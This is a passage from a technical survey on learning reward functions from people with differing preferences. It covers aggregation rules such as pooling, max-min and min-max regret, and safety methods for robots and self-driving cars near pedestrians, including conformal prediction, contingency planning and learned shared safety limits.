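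Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this result and point out that it is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule. The option with the most wins need not have the highest average reward, as an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows. Three equally common types, A, B and C, judge summaries of different lengths:

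| Length | A's reward | B's reward | C's reward | Average reward | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The pooled model chooses medium, which has the lowest average reward. Type A strongly prefers long to medium, but each answer counts as only one vote, however strong the preference. Type B prefers medium to long and type C prefers medium to short, and these votes, together with A's and B's other votes, give medium a narrow lead. Doubling everyone's rewards would raise medium's share to 58.8% and lower the other two to 45.6% each, without changing the order of the average rewards.

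Pooling can do more damage when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so a pooled model learns to leave it out. Low-income students then miss information they need to afford college, all to spare the majority a small inconvenience.

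With linear rewards, the pooled fit gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves that if feature differences follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights are proportional to a weighted average of everyone's weights. Each person counts in proportion to the average of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing the first option. This average is close to zero for someone whose answers are nearly certain, so that person has little influence on the pooled fit.

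In the earlier speed example, 60% of people have a weight of 2 and 40% have −4, for an average of −0.4. If speed differences have a standard deviation of 1, each person who likes speed counts 1.7 times as much in the pooled weight as each person who dislikes it. The pooled weight is therefore positive, and the robot goes faster even though going slower has the higher average reward.

The pooled ranking also depends on which options the robot shows. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the pooled ranking in 306 of them, and the top option in 136. When a robot selects its own questions, a selection rule designed to learn quickly therefore also affects which option wins.

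Pooling sometimes works. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks options by average reward if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on the distribution. Two groups with opposite opinions about the same shelf violate this assumption, but small personal differences spread evenly across all the options might roughly satisfy it.

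### Trying to recover the average reward

Anonymous answers aren't enough to rank a fixed list of options by average reward, because the percentage of people who prefer one option to another also depends on how much people differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, which contains the impossibility proof described earlier, uses pairs of answers from the same person to estimate these differences and make an approximate correction to the pooled fit.

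The paper then asks what a designer could do with much better data, in which one member of every type answers every question. It considers "direct" methods, which train the system's behaviour on the answers without fitting reward functions first. With equally common types, the questions on which everyone agrees are enough to learn the average:

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the types' reward differences)

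For two types with differences of 2 and −1, both choose A 23.7% of the time and both choose B 8.7% of the time. The ratio of these is e¹, which matches the sum of the differences, 1. But the method discards the other 68% of the questions, where the two types disagree. With ten indifferent types, it would discard 99.8%.

The paper proves that, for more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for the direct methods it studies. Any such method that converges to the right answer with unlimited data must ignore every question on which the types disagree. A designer therefore has to choose between this convergence, called consistency, and using data efficiently.

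In a test with a language model and three simulated types, using only unanimous answers raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers got these answers by resampling the types' choices on each question until all three agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded answers.

This trade-off doesn't apply to a robot that has already learned a mixture. The paper recommends fitting a reward function for each type and averaging them, which uses all the data and can still converge to the right answer. This approach requires being able to identify the types.

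Aouad and colleagues' "sign estimator" avoids fitting the types. It chooses the weights that correctly predict the most answers, ignoring how large each majority is. It works if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that each deviation from the average preference is as common as its opposite. The majority on each question then favours the option with the higher average reward. With suitably varied features, the estimator converges to the direction of the average weights, though not their size. Halving the error takes about eight times as many answers, compared with four times for an ordinary fit of a correct model.

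Symmetry allows the method to escape the impossibility result, since adding indifferent people to one side of the average would break the symmetry. But symmetry is a demanding condition for the mixtures considered here, because a population of two types is symmetric only if each type has exactly half the people. In the 60/40 speed example, the sign estimator chooses the faster option, as the pooled fit does, because most answers favour it. It would not help the low-income students either.

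The experiment did not require symmetry. GPT-4o-mini simulated 200 people from summaries of real survey responses and judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The angle between the learned and true average weights fell from 63° with a pooled fit to 41° with the sign estimator. Disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from about 12% to 8%.

The sign estimator also beat mixtures of two, three and five groups fitted by EM, even though EM used data on which answers came from the same person. Two groups improved on the pooled fit, but more groups did worse. This was a hard setting for a mixture because each simulated person answered only five questions and the model had 2,880 features. The 2026 ICML version, also titled *The Sign Estimator*, reports better predictions than the standard method on real human feedback as well.

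### Protecting the worst-served group

A high average can still leave one group with something it dislikes. The max-min rule judges each policy, or way of behaving, by the group that gets the least from it:

choose π to maximise minₘ E[Rₘ(ξ)], with ξ produced by π

For language models, Chakraborty and colleagues also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Their algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward, adjusts the policy to favour that group, and repeats. The worst-off group may change between rounds.

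In a first test with two groups of equal size, a pooled reward model predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the majority was 71.6%.

In a test of the resulting language models on only 50 prompts, GPT-4 judged the max-min model's responses better than the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's preferences and 60.0% by the second's. A pooled model trained on ten times as many users from the first group as from the second scored 55.1% and 45.1%. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the max-min model on equal groups, so it is fairer to compare it with the pooled model trained on equal groups, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%. This reduces the max-min model's advantage for the second group from 15 points to eight.

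The max-min rule can only protect a group whose reward function the system has learned well. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a film-review experiment from the same paper, the rule served the minority poorly until the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Their shared model of preferences is meant to help when the minority supplies less than that.

Chidambaram and colleagues prefer to minimise the largest regret. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy, minus the reward it gets from the policy everyone shares:

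choose π to minimise maxₘ (E[Rₘ(ξ)] under m's best policy − E[Rₘ(ξ)] under π)

They tested a simplified version on a language model, with simulated users who answered like poll respondents in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. This version's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single pooled model and 3.54 for choosing at random among the four groups' own models.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose a delivery robot can drive slowly or fast through a building used by two groups:

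| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious group's reward | 1 | 0 |
| Hurried group's reward | 2 | 5 |
| Lowest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 3 | 1 |

Under max-min, the robot drives slowly, because the lowest reward is then 1 instead of 0. Under min-max regret, it drives fast, because the hurried group loses 3 in reward if it drives slowly, while the cautious group loses only 1 if it drives fast. Max-min gives priority to people who are badly off whatever the robot does, while min-max regret gives priority to those for whom the robot's choice makes a large difference.

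### Comparing rewards between people

Both rules use numbers that comparisons don't fully determine. Adding 5 to both of the cautious group's rewards doesn't change its predicted answers, but it makes slow worth 6 and fast worth 5 to this group. The lowest reward across groups is then 2 for slow and 5 for fast, so max-min switches to fast. The regrets stay the same because each is a difference between two rewards of the same group, so the added 5 cancels out.

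Min-max regret is vulnerable to a change of scale instead. Suppose the cautious group really cares four times as much but answers a quarter as consistently, so slow is worth 4 and fast is worth 0. Its answers would be the same as before, but driving fast would now cause a regret of 4, so the rule would switch to slow. Average reward would also switch if the groups are equally large.

| Rule | Can adding a constant to one group's rewards change the choice? | Can rescaling one group's rewards change the choice, if its answers stay the same? |
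|---|---|---|
| Average reward | No | Yes |
| Max-min reward | Yes | Yes |
| Min-max regret | No | Yes |
| Share of comparisons won | No | No |

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues against max-min because of the arbitrary constants in the rewards. It proves that, under weak conditions, a rule must be a weighted sum if it combines the groups' rewards for each option separately and always gives the same ranking for the same answers. The theorem doesn't cover regret, which also depends on each group's best option. It also assumes we know how consistently people answer, so it doesn't remove the problem of scale for any rule. The share of comparisons an option wins avoids the problems of both constants and scale, which is an argument for pooling despite its faults. But it avoids them by ignoring how much people care.

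A designer can set the constants by choosing a common baseline. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure each person's gain over a random choice between the two options. Max-min then maximizes the smallest of these gains.

Fixing the scale requires a moral or practical assumption. The designer could give each group's best option a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0, but then someone who barely cares about the outcome would count as much as someone to whom it matters a great deal. The designer could also measure rewards in seconds, by asking people how many extra seconds they would wait to get the option they prefer. This assumes that a second of waiting is equally bad for everyone.

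### Personalising or compromising

If the robot's behaviour affects only the person in front of it, personalising has a strong advantage because nobody has to give anything up for someone else. In PREC's simulations, for example, robots generally suited users better with a policy for each group than with one for everyone, except when answers were very scarce. Personalising also reduces the need to compare rewards between people. The robot still has to weigh one type's rewards against another's while it is unsure which type the person is, but less so as it learns.

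Choosing among several policies requires asking each new person questions, storing and checking every policy, and risking a wrong guess about which one fits. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of safety or truth should take priority over individual wishes. A single compromise policy also works immediately, even for people who never answer a question.

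In a shared space, recognising everyone perfectly may not settle anything. The two shelf users from the first section live with the same banana on the same shelf:

| Shelf | First user | Second user | Average, weighted 60/40 | Average, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −2 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The first user gave 60% of the answers, so a robot that uses the mixing weights as votes chooses the top shelf. But answering more questions shouldn't give one user more say. If each user gets one vote, the three shelves tie on average reward. A robot using either max-min or min-max regret chooses the bottom shelf, which isn't either user's favorite but which neither strongly dislikes. Alternating between the top and middle shelves gives each user an average reward of 0. Whether they would prefer alternation to the bottom shelf depends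 on things the model leaves out, such as whether one bad day matters more than one good day.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study decisions like this, where one system acts for several people. With linear rewards, they can maximise average welfare while limiting how much any person or group loses, and max-min is a special case. With such a limit, a household robot could follow the majority on small matters without overriding anyone's strongest objections. The limit is meaningful only to the extent that the common scale used to compare people's losses is meaningful.

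Residents may also have a reason to answer dishonestly when their answers affect what happens to other residents. Under the Borda count, someone who likes the top shelf best and the bottom shelf second can help the top shelf by claiming to like the bottom one least. Under average reward, people can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking one person at random and following that person's preferences removes the incentive, because a person's answers count only if that person is picked. Their framework also allows a separate vote on each decision, which ignores how strongly people claim to feel.

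The evidence for these compromise rules comes mostly from language models, usually with simulated users. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate theirs with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. The robot evidence, from PREC and from Myers and colleagues' lunar lander, mainly concerns personalisation in simulation. Neither study had a robot act for two people with conflicting wishes at once. Unlike a chatbot giving a single response, a physical robot can drive slowly near a cautious person and speed up once it is alone with a hurried one, so it needs a compromise only when both are close by.

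## Whether the learned models hold up when safety is at stake

A robot can use a learned mixture as its own objective, by acting on one or more of the reward functions, or to predict what the people around it will do. The abstract of Sadigh's grant, on the Future of Life Institute's website, has an example of each. Passengers in a self-driving car may differ in how cautiously they want it to drive, and a robot arm has to predict how the person working beside it will move. A poor objective produces behaviour that somebody dislikes, and sometimes an accident. Even with a perfect objective, a robot can collide with a person if it predicts their movements poorly.

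In both uses, the model has to work for people who never took part in the study. A passenger can answer a few questions at the start of a ride, but a pedestrian can't. The model also has to work in new situations. If people compared clips in which a car passed pedestrians at a distance of one to three metres, the weighted sum will still give a reward for passing at 30 centimetres, but none of their answers support that reward.

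Using a learned reward function to predict people's behavior assumes that what they say they prefer matches what they do. If people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do, as in the driving study that Bıyık cites, a reward function learned from their answers could suit them as passengers but predict their own driving badly.

### A car and a pedestrian

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. Driving on gains 1 if the pedestrian waits and costs 100 if the pedestrian steps out. Stopping gains and costs nothing. If the pedestrian steps out with probability q, the expected value of driving on is

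(1 − q) × 1 − q × 100 = 1 − 101q

The car should therefore drive on only if q is below 1/101, or about 1%.

Now suppose the car's model contains two types. Patient pedestrians step out 0.1% of the time and hurried ones 50% of the time. The car is 94% sure that this pedestrian is patient, which is as sure as two matching answers made the robot in the previous section. Then

q = 0.94 × 0.001 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 3.1%

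and driving on has an expected value of −2.1. The car would need to be 98.2% sure. If patient pedestrians stepped out 1% of the time, even complete certainty about the type would not be enough.

The car has to infer a pedestrian's type from movement. Suppose 60% of pedestrians are patient, and that patient pedestrians stand completely still in 95% of seconds and hurried ones in 50%. After eight still seconds, Bayes' rule gives a 99.6% probability that the pedestrian is patient. The car calculates a 0.3% chance that the pedestrian will step out, and drives on.

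But suppose one pedestrian in ten belongs to a third type that the model lacks. These pedestrians are looking at their phones, and they stand as still as patient ones but step out 10% of the time. After eight still seconds, the true chance of stepping out is 1.8%, which is six times the car's estimate and too high for the car to drive on. Watching for longer raises the car's confidence but doesn't correct its estimate, because patient and distracted pedestrians stand equally still. The check on how well the best type fits, described in the previous section, doesn't detect the problem either.

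The designer could add a type for unfamiliar people, as in the previous section. If the car starts with a 5% chance that the pedestrian is someone who stands still like a patient person but steps out half the time, its estimate after the pedestrian has stood still for eight seconds is 4.3%, so it stops for everyone. The car's behaviour then depends mostly on numbers that the designer chose without data.

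### The cost of an accident

The 1% limit comes from the penalty of 100, which ordinary comparisons can hardly measure. Suppose people compare a clip of a car stopping with a clip of a collision. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who gives the collision a penalty of 10 would choose the collision clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, and someone who gives it a penalty of 100 would effectively never choose it. We couldn't tell these two people apart from a realistic number of answers, yet a penalty of 10 would allow the car to drive on whenever the risk was below 9%.

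A designer could instead ask people to compare risks, such as a short delay with a 1% chance of a collision. The answers would reveal more about how bad people consider a collision, provided that they weigh chances as the model assumes, but there is good evidence that they often don't.

### How people choose under risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a late-return fine. They varied the chance that the light would turn red (5% or 95%), how much participants knew about that chance, and whether participants had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide.

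Most participants stopped in every condition. Stopping had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was 95%, but not when it was 5%, where accelerating was better. The usual model of a noisily rational person applies the Bradley–Terry model to expected rewards, so it always gives the option with the higher expected reward a probability of at least one half. It therefore can't reproduce a majority that stops at 5%, whatever its rationality coefficient.

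Kwon and colleagues compared the noisily rational model with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which losses can count for more than equal gains, and people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, the prediction error was −5.7 for prospect theory and −3.3 for the noisily rational model. Prospect theory's whole advantage came from the 5% condition.

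They then tested the model on a Fetch robot that stacked cups with a person. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood but fell 80% of the time, so its expected score was 21. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower, and the ten people in a laboratory study chose it in 75% of trials. A robot whose model predicted that they would prefer the unstable tower often reached for the same cup as its partner. When the robot used prospect theory, the pair finished significantly faster and its arm travelled a significantly shorter distance, which the researchers used as an indicator of safety.

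These results show that the usual model can fail, but the comparison favors prospect theory. Prospect theory has several extra parameters, and Kwon and colleagues seem to have measured prediction error on the same choices they used to fit the models. The failures also occurred where the options were close in expected reward. When the expected rewards were far apart, participants chose the better option in 93% of trials. For a car at its 1% limit, driving on and stopping are almost equally good, so its decision falls in the range where the usual model failed. The experiments covered single decisions with known rewards, apart from a simulated grid world with longer sequences.

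Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, apply prospect theory to learning rewards from comparisons. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for the theory in 1992, people treat a 1% chance of a loss like a 4% chance, and a 50% chance like a 45% chance. For a collision with a true penalty of 100, a learner that assumes people use the true probabilities would infer a penalty of about 400 from answers about the 1% risk and about 91 from answers about the 50% risk, so no single penalty fits both sets of answers.

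In the simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians, and each of its seven possible actions leads to a range of outcomes. One learner estimated both the reward weights and the users' attitude to risk, while a simpler one assumed that users maximise expected reward. The first chose better actions when the simulated users followed prospect theory, but the simpler one did better when they maximised expected reward. The test involved no real people, and accidents had modest stakes. The true weight was −0.25 on collisions and 0.30 on progress, although the two features may have different scales.

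Two people who value outcomes identically but differ in their attitude to risk, weighing small chances differently, will give different answers, and a mixture model without probability weighting may assign them different reward functions. People do seem to differ in this way. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people reach for targets while physically coupled to a robot that helped or disturbed them with probabilities between 10% and 90%. The participants' perception of these probabilities could differ from the true values and varied greatly between individuals.

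Prospect theory may be the wrong structure. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative called risk allostasis, in which drivers adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they feel at a target level. They would therefore drive faster on a safer road. According to the survey, such models match recorded driving better than models of drivers who maximise efficiency.

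When a robot adopts people's answers as its own objective, its designer must also decide whether to correct their mistakes about risk. If passengers overestimate a 1% risk, the designer can have the robot drive more as they would want if they judged the risk accurately, or can respect their caution as it is. A robot that only predicts people should model the mistake.

### When the right driving style changes within seconds

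A person's type may also be the wrong guide to how a robot should act at a particular moment. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, studied situations where a small change requires the opposite action. For example, the robot's car can complete a left turn if an oncoming car slows down, but has to stop if that car speeds up slightly.

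One driving policy learned to imitate aggressive driving, and another learned to imitate timid driving. A third policy, trained by trial and error in simulation, chose between the two every few time steps. Its reward included a small penalty for each moment that passed and an extremely large one for a collision.

In five near-accident scenarios, the switching policy collided less often than the aggressive policy. It collided about as often as the timid policy but finished faster. It generally used the timid style where a collision was likely and the aggressive style elsewhere. The policy that imitated the mixed demonstrations directly never learned when each style was appropriate. In one scenario, its trips were either mildly aggressive or mildly timid. In a separate study, 49 people rated clips of a car merging into traffic and significantly preferred the switching policy.

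A passenger's preference for timid driving therefore doesn't mean that the car should always drive timidly. The mixing weights can't be used to decide when each style is safe, because they only measure how common the types are. Cao and colleagues prove that choosing between two styles at random can do worse than keeping to one, even when the true reward is a compromise between the two styles' rewards. Their policy used a designer-supplied collision penalty to learn when to switch styles. The styles came from demonstrations, mostly by hand-coded drivers, so the study doesn't test types learned from comparisons.

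### Lowering confidence after a surprise

When people act in ways to which the model assigns low probability, the robot can rely less on the model. One method treats the rationality coefficient as unknown and updates its estimate as the robot observes people. If the coefficient is zero, every action is equally likely under the model.

Suppose the model gives a pedestrian a reward difference of 4 in favour of waiting. The car starts 99% sure that the coefficient is 1 and leaves a 1% chance that it is 0:

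| Steps towards the road so far | Confidence in the model | Predicted chance of another step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 78% | 12% |
| 2 | 11% | 45% |

If the car had kept the coefficient fixed at 1, it would still predict a 1.8% chance after two steps. Updating the coefficient requires no new types, because it only makes the prediction less specific. But it doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid collisions, and it works only if the pedestrian does something unexpected early enough, whereas the distracted pedestrian does nothing unexpected until the dangerous step.

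Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without assuming that the model of people is right. The robot predicts a path for each of N people and records, for each person, the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths. It then chooses a radius that covers a fraction 1 − α of these N errors, with a small correction for sample size. A new person stays within that radius of the predicted path with probability at least 1 − α, so a plan that avoids the whole area is at least that safe. For a 99% guarantee, the robot needs at least 99 recorded encounters, and with exactly 99 it has to use the largest error as the radius.

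The guarantee holds only on average across all people. At the 99% level, people of a type that makes up 2% of the population could leave the predicted area half the time without violating the guarantee. Calibrating each type separately would solve this, but the robot would need at least 99 encounters with each type and would have to know which type each person is.

The guarantee also assumes that new encounters resemble the recorded ones, and people react to the robot. Pedestrians who crossed in front of a slow car may behave differently when the car speeds up. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this in rounds:

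1. The car starts with a radius large enough to be safe, for example 2 metres.
2. It drives with a plan based on that radius and records what pedestrians do.
3. It calculates a new radius from these recordings and adds a margin for how much pedestrians might change their behaviour in response to the next plan.
4. It switches to the new plan and repeats the process.

Each plan is then safe with probability at least 1 − α, and this guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. The method assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a limited change in the pedestrian's path, and that the designer knows the limit. This assumption is harder to satisfy when behaviour changes abruptly, as Cao and colleagues describe. If a pedestrian decides to cross once the car drops below a certain speed, a tiny change in the plan can move the pedestrian by several metres.

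The guarantee also needs a lot of data when the required safety level is high. For 99% safety with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 15,000 recorded encounters in each round, compared with about 150 for 90% safety. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) uses a similar iterative approach, which raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods in simulations with two or three moving agents.

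### Keeping a safe way out

A car that is unsure of a pedestrian's type can use contingency planning, in which the first part of the plan is the same for every type and the plan then branches. The shared part must end while the car can still carry out the safe branch.

Suppose the car is 25 metres from the crossing and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop, so it can watch the pedestrian for 1.5 seconds before deciding. At 5 metres per second it needs 2.5 metres and can watch for 4.5 seconds. With the two types above, the car has to see the pedestrian stand still for six seconds to become 98.2% sure that the pedestrian is patient, so it has to approach at just under 4 metres per second.

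A plan that covers only the learned types may not protect against other behavior. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a planner that accounts for every movement another road user could physically make within the traffic rules. It focuses on road users hidden from view, such as the cyclist behind a truck whom a self-driving Waymo car hit in San Francisco in 2024. The planner chooses an efficient plan for the most likely future, in which nobody emerges, as long as there is always a safe fallback that covers every place a hidden road user could have reached. If nobody appears where someone would have been visible, the set of possible places shrinks and the car can go faster.

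Nyberg and colleagues' method guarantees that the car will not collide with hidden road users who follow the rules, provided the car correctly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight. They tested it in a simulated scenario where it controlled only the car's speed. The method doesn't use preference types, so a missing type can't undermine the guarantee. However, the guarantee doesn't cover a distracted pedestrian who steps out illegally. If the planner also allowed for that, the car would have to slow down for everyone at the kerb.

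Other planners accept a small risk. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, defines the problem as minimising a cost function while staying safe with probability at least 1 − ε. If a planner computes that probability from a learned mixture, the guarantee is only as reliable as the mixture.

Planning for many types also takes computing time. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) treats another agent's possible intentions as separate hypotheses and keeps a fallback trajectory in case the expected one is wrong. Going from two hypotheses to ten multiplied the computing time by 83 for an earlier method and by about 10 for the new one. Planning with a mixture of many types may therefore be too slow for a moving car unless the planner ignores the unlikely types, which may be the dangerous ones.

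### Acting to reveal the type

The car can also do something that patient and hurried pedestrians respond to differently, such as slowing down early and watching whether the pedestrian starts to cross. In the example, a car that is 94% sure gains nothing by stopping and expects to lose 2.1 by driving on. If this test perfectly revealed whether the pedestrian was patient or hurried, the car would drive on in 94% of cases and gain an average of 0.9 each time. The test would be worth up to 0.85, which is most of the benefit of not having to stop.

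The test has to be safe for every type of person, including types missing from the model, so slowing down is better than edging forward to see who gives way. Different types also have to react to the test in visibly different ways. A distracted pedestrian may not react at all, and the car could mistake this for patience.

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) addresses both uncertainty and missing behaviours when the car can't fully see a pedestrian. Its planner gives extra value to actions that help the car find out whether the pedestrian is visible. Before choosing an action, it also adds simulated pedestrians who suddenly surge forward, turn back or freeze, even if the car's current estimates make this unlikely. This protects against surprises that the designer thought of, so it would cover a distracted pedestrian only if someone had added one.

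### Planning for the bad cases

An action can have a high expected value and still carry a small chance of disaster. The designer could instead apply the max-min rule to the pedestrian's possible types. In the example, driving on has an expected value of −49.5 if the pedestrian is hurried, so the car stops as long as that type has any probability. Bayes' rule never reduces the probability to exactly zero, so the car would stop for every pedestrian. To avoid this, the designer has to ignore types below some probability, and the car's safety then depends on that cut-off.

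Conditional value at risk is a compromise that averages the outcomes in the worst part of the distribution, for example the worst 10%. After the pedestrian has stood still for eight seconds, the car is 99.6% sure that the pedestrian is patient, and the expected value of driving on is 0.7. But the worst 10% combines the 0.4% chance of a hurried pedestrian with 9.6% from patient ones, and its average is −1.1. The car therefore waits until it is 99.8% sure, which happens after the pedestrian has stood still for ten seconds.

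Both rules protect against unlikely types only if those types are on the list, so neither helps with the distracted pedestrian. After the pedestrian has stood still for ten seconds, the car drives on, although the true chance of the pedestrian stepping out is still 1.7%. Tung and colleagues add that planners based on conditional value at risk make the robot careful but don't model how people respond to risk. The max-min experiments in the previous section protected groups from poor service rather than injury.

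### Learning limits that everyone shares

People who want different things may still agree about what is dangerous. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) tries to learn these shared limits from comparisons made by a mixed group of users. Each user's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part, which subtracts a large penalty K whenever the robot does something unsafe.

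Suppose each clip has L steps and the personal reward at each step lies between −r and r. The total personal rewards of two clips can then differ by at most 2Lr. If K is larger than 2Lr, every user prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one, and with unlimited data, even a single pooled reward function ranks all safe clips above all unsafe ones. For clips of 50 steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1 at each step, K has to exceed 100.

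The pooled function also includes the majority's personal preferences, which interfere when the robot uses the function for a new task. Lin and Brown therefore use the encoder of Poddar and colleagues to learn a code for each user, and train a set of skills that suit different codes. A higher-level policy then chooses among the skills to do the new task. Cao and colleagues used the same two-level structure, but with demonstrations instead of comparisons. If every skill is optimal for its learned reward function, any combination of skills is safe.

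This condition is demanding because a skill has to be optimal even in situations it would never have created. For example, if the policy switches from a fast skill to a slow one halfway across a junction, the slow skill must avoid the danger of stopping there. Lin and Brown also prove that suboptimal skills weaken the guarantee, because the bound on the number of violations grows with how far the skills are from optimal.

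In six simulated control environments, the method's two versions averaged 2% and 3% of the safety violations of a robot that ignored safety, and earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a method that knew the true limits. Adding the pooled reward function to the task reward with equal weight led to 5% of the violations and 82% of the reward. In one environment, the method's two versions still had 7% and 17% of the violations, so the method appears to reduce danger greatly but not to guarantee safety.

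When Lin and Brown flipped some of the answers at random, safety got worse but the task reward hardly changed. A designer who checked only the task reward would therefore miss the problem. They also warn that real people may disagree about safety or give misleading answers.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, by Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), learns shared limits from unlabelled demonstrations instead. It fits the types by EM and builds a list of forbidden places, adding a place if nobody visited it and forbidding it makes the demonstrations noticeably more likely. If people keep detouring around a place that would have been on their way, they probably weren't allowed to enter it.

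In a small grid world, ten demonstrations came from someone who liked grass and ten from someone who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless squares that nobody had visited. These errors make a robot less useful but not more dangerous. The method can also make the opposite error. It never forbids a place that appears in a demonstration, so one careless demonstrator could make it permanently accept a dangerous place.

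Over 50 repetitions, the method found 95.5% of the forbidden squares with two types and 93.5% with one. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs. In this simple world, the robot learned what to avoid almost as well without separating the types.

Of these researchers, only Lin and Brown learned from comparisons by users who want different things, and those users were simulated. Tung and colleagues also learned from comparisons, but from one kind of simulated user at a time. The conformal and contingency methods predict movement and don't use learned preferences. None of the studies used a mixture learned from real people's comparisons to control a robot near people or to predict what those people would do.

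### Whether safety limits should depend on the type

A designer can also add a safety filter, which checks each plan against fixed rules, such as a minimum distance, and replaces any plan that breaks them with a fallback. Nyberg and colleagues note that the filter's interventions can be uncomfortable if the planner doesn't take the filter into account. A filter can work with any reward function, so it still applies when the system is wrong about someone's type.

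The main argument for giving everyone the same limits is that if a robot is wrong about a person's type, that person is the one who might get hurt. A robot that passes closer to people who seem relaxed will sometimes pass too close to someone who isn't. Comparisons are also weak evidence about accidents, as the calculation with costs of 10 and 100 showed. Fixed limits are also easier to test, which extends the argument in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that a few policies are easier to validate than one for each user.

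However, people differ in how much closeness and speed they tolerate from a robot. A distance that seems normal to a warehouse worker may frighten a patient who is learning to walk again, and the fright can cause a fall. A single limit strict enough for the patient could make the robot useless in the warehouse.

These arguments are compatible if preferences can only make the robot more careful. A designer could set a minimum distance of half a metre for everyone and let the learned type add to that distance. The robot would start at 1.5 metres from a stranger and move closer only as strong evidence accumulated that the person didn't mind. A mistake about the person's type could still bring the robot close enough to frighten them, but not closer than half a metre.

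The minimum can vary with things the robot can observe, such as whether the person is a child or uses a walking frame, because these affect how badly the person could be hurt, whatever their preferences are. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the driving example, raising the penalty for a collision from 100 to 10,000 lowers the acceptable chance of one from about 1% to 0.01%. The pedestrian has as much at stake in that decision as the passenger, but a car that learns only from its passengers gets no input from pedestrians.
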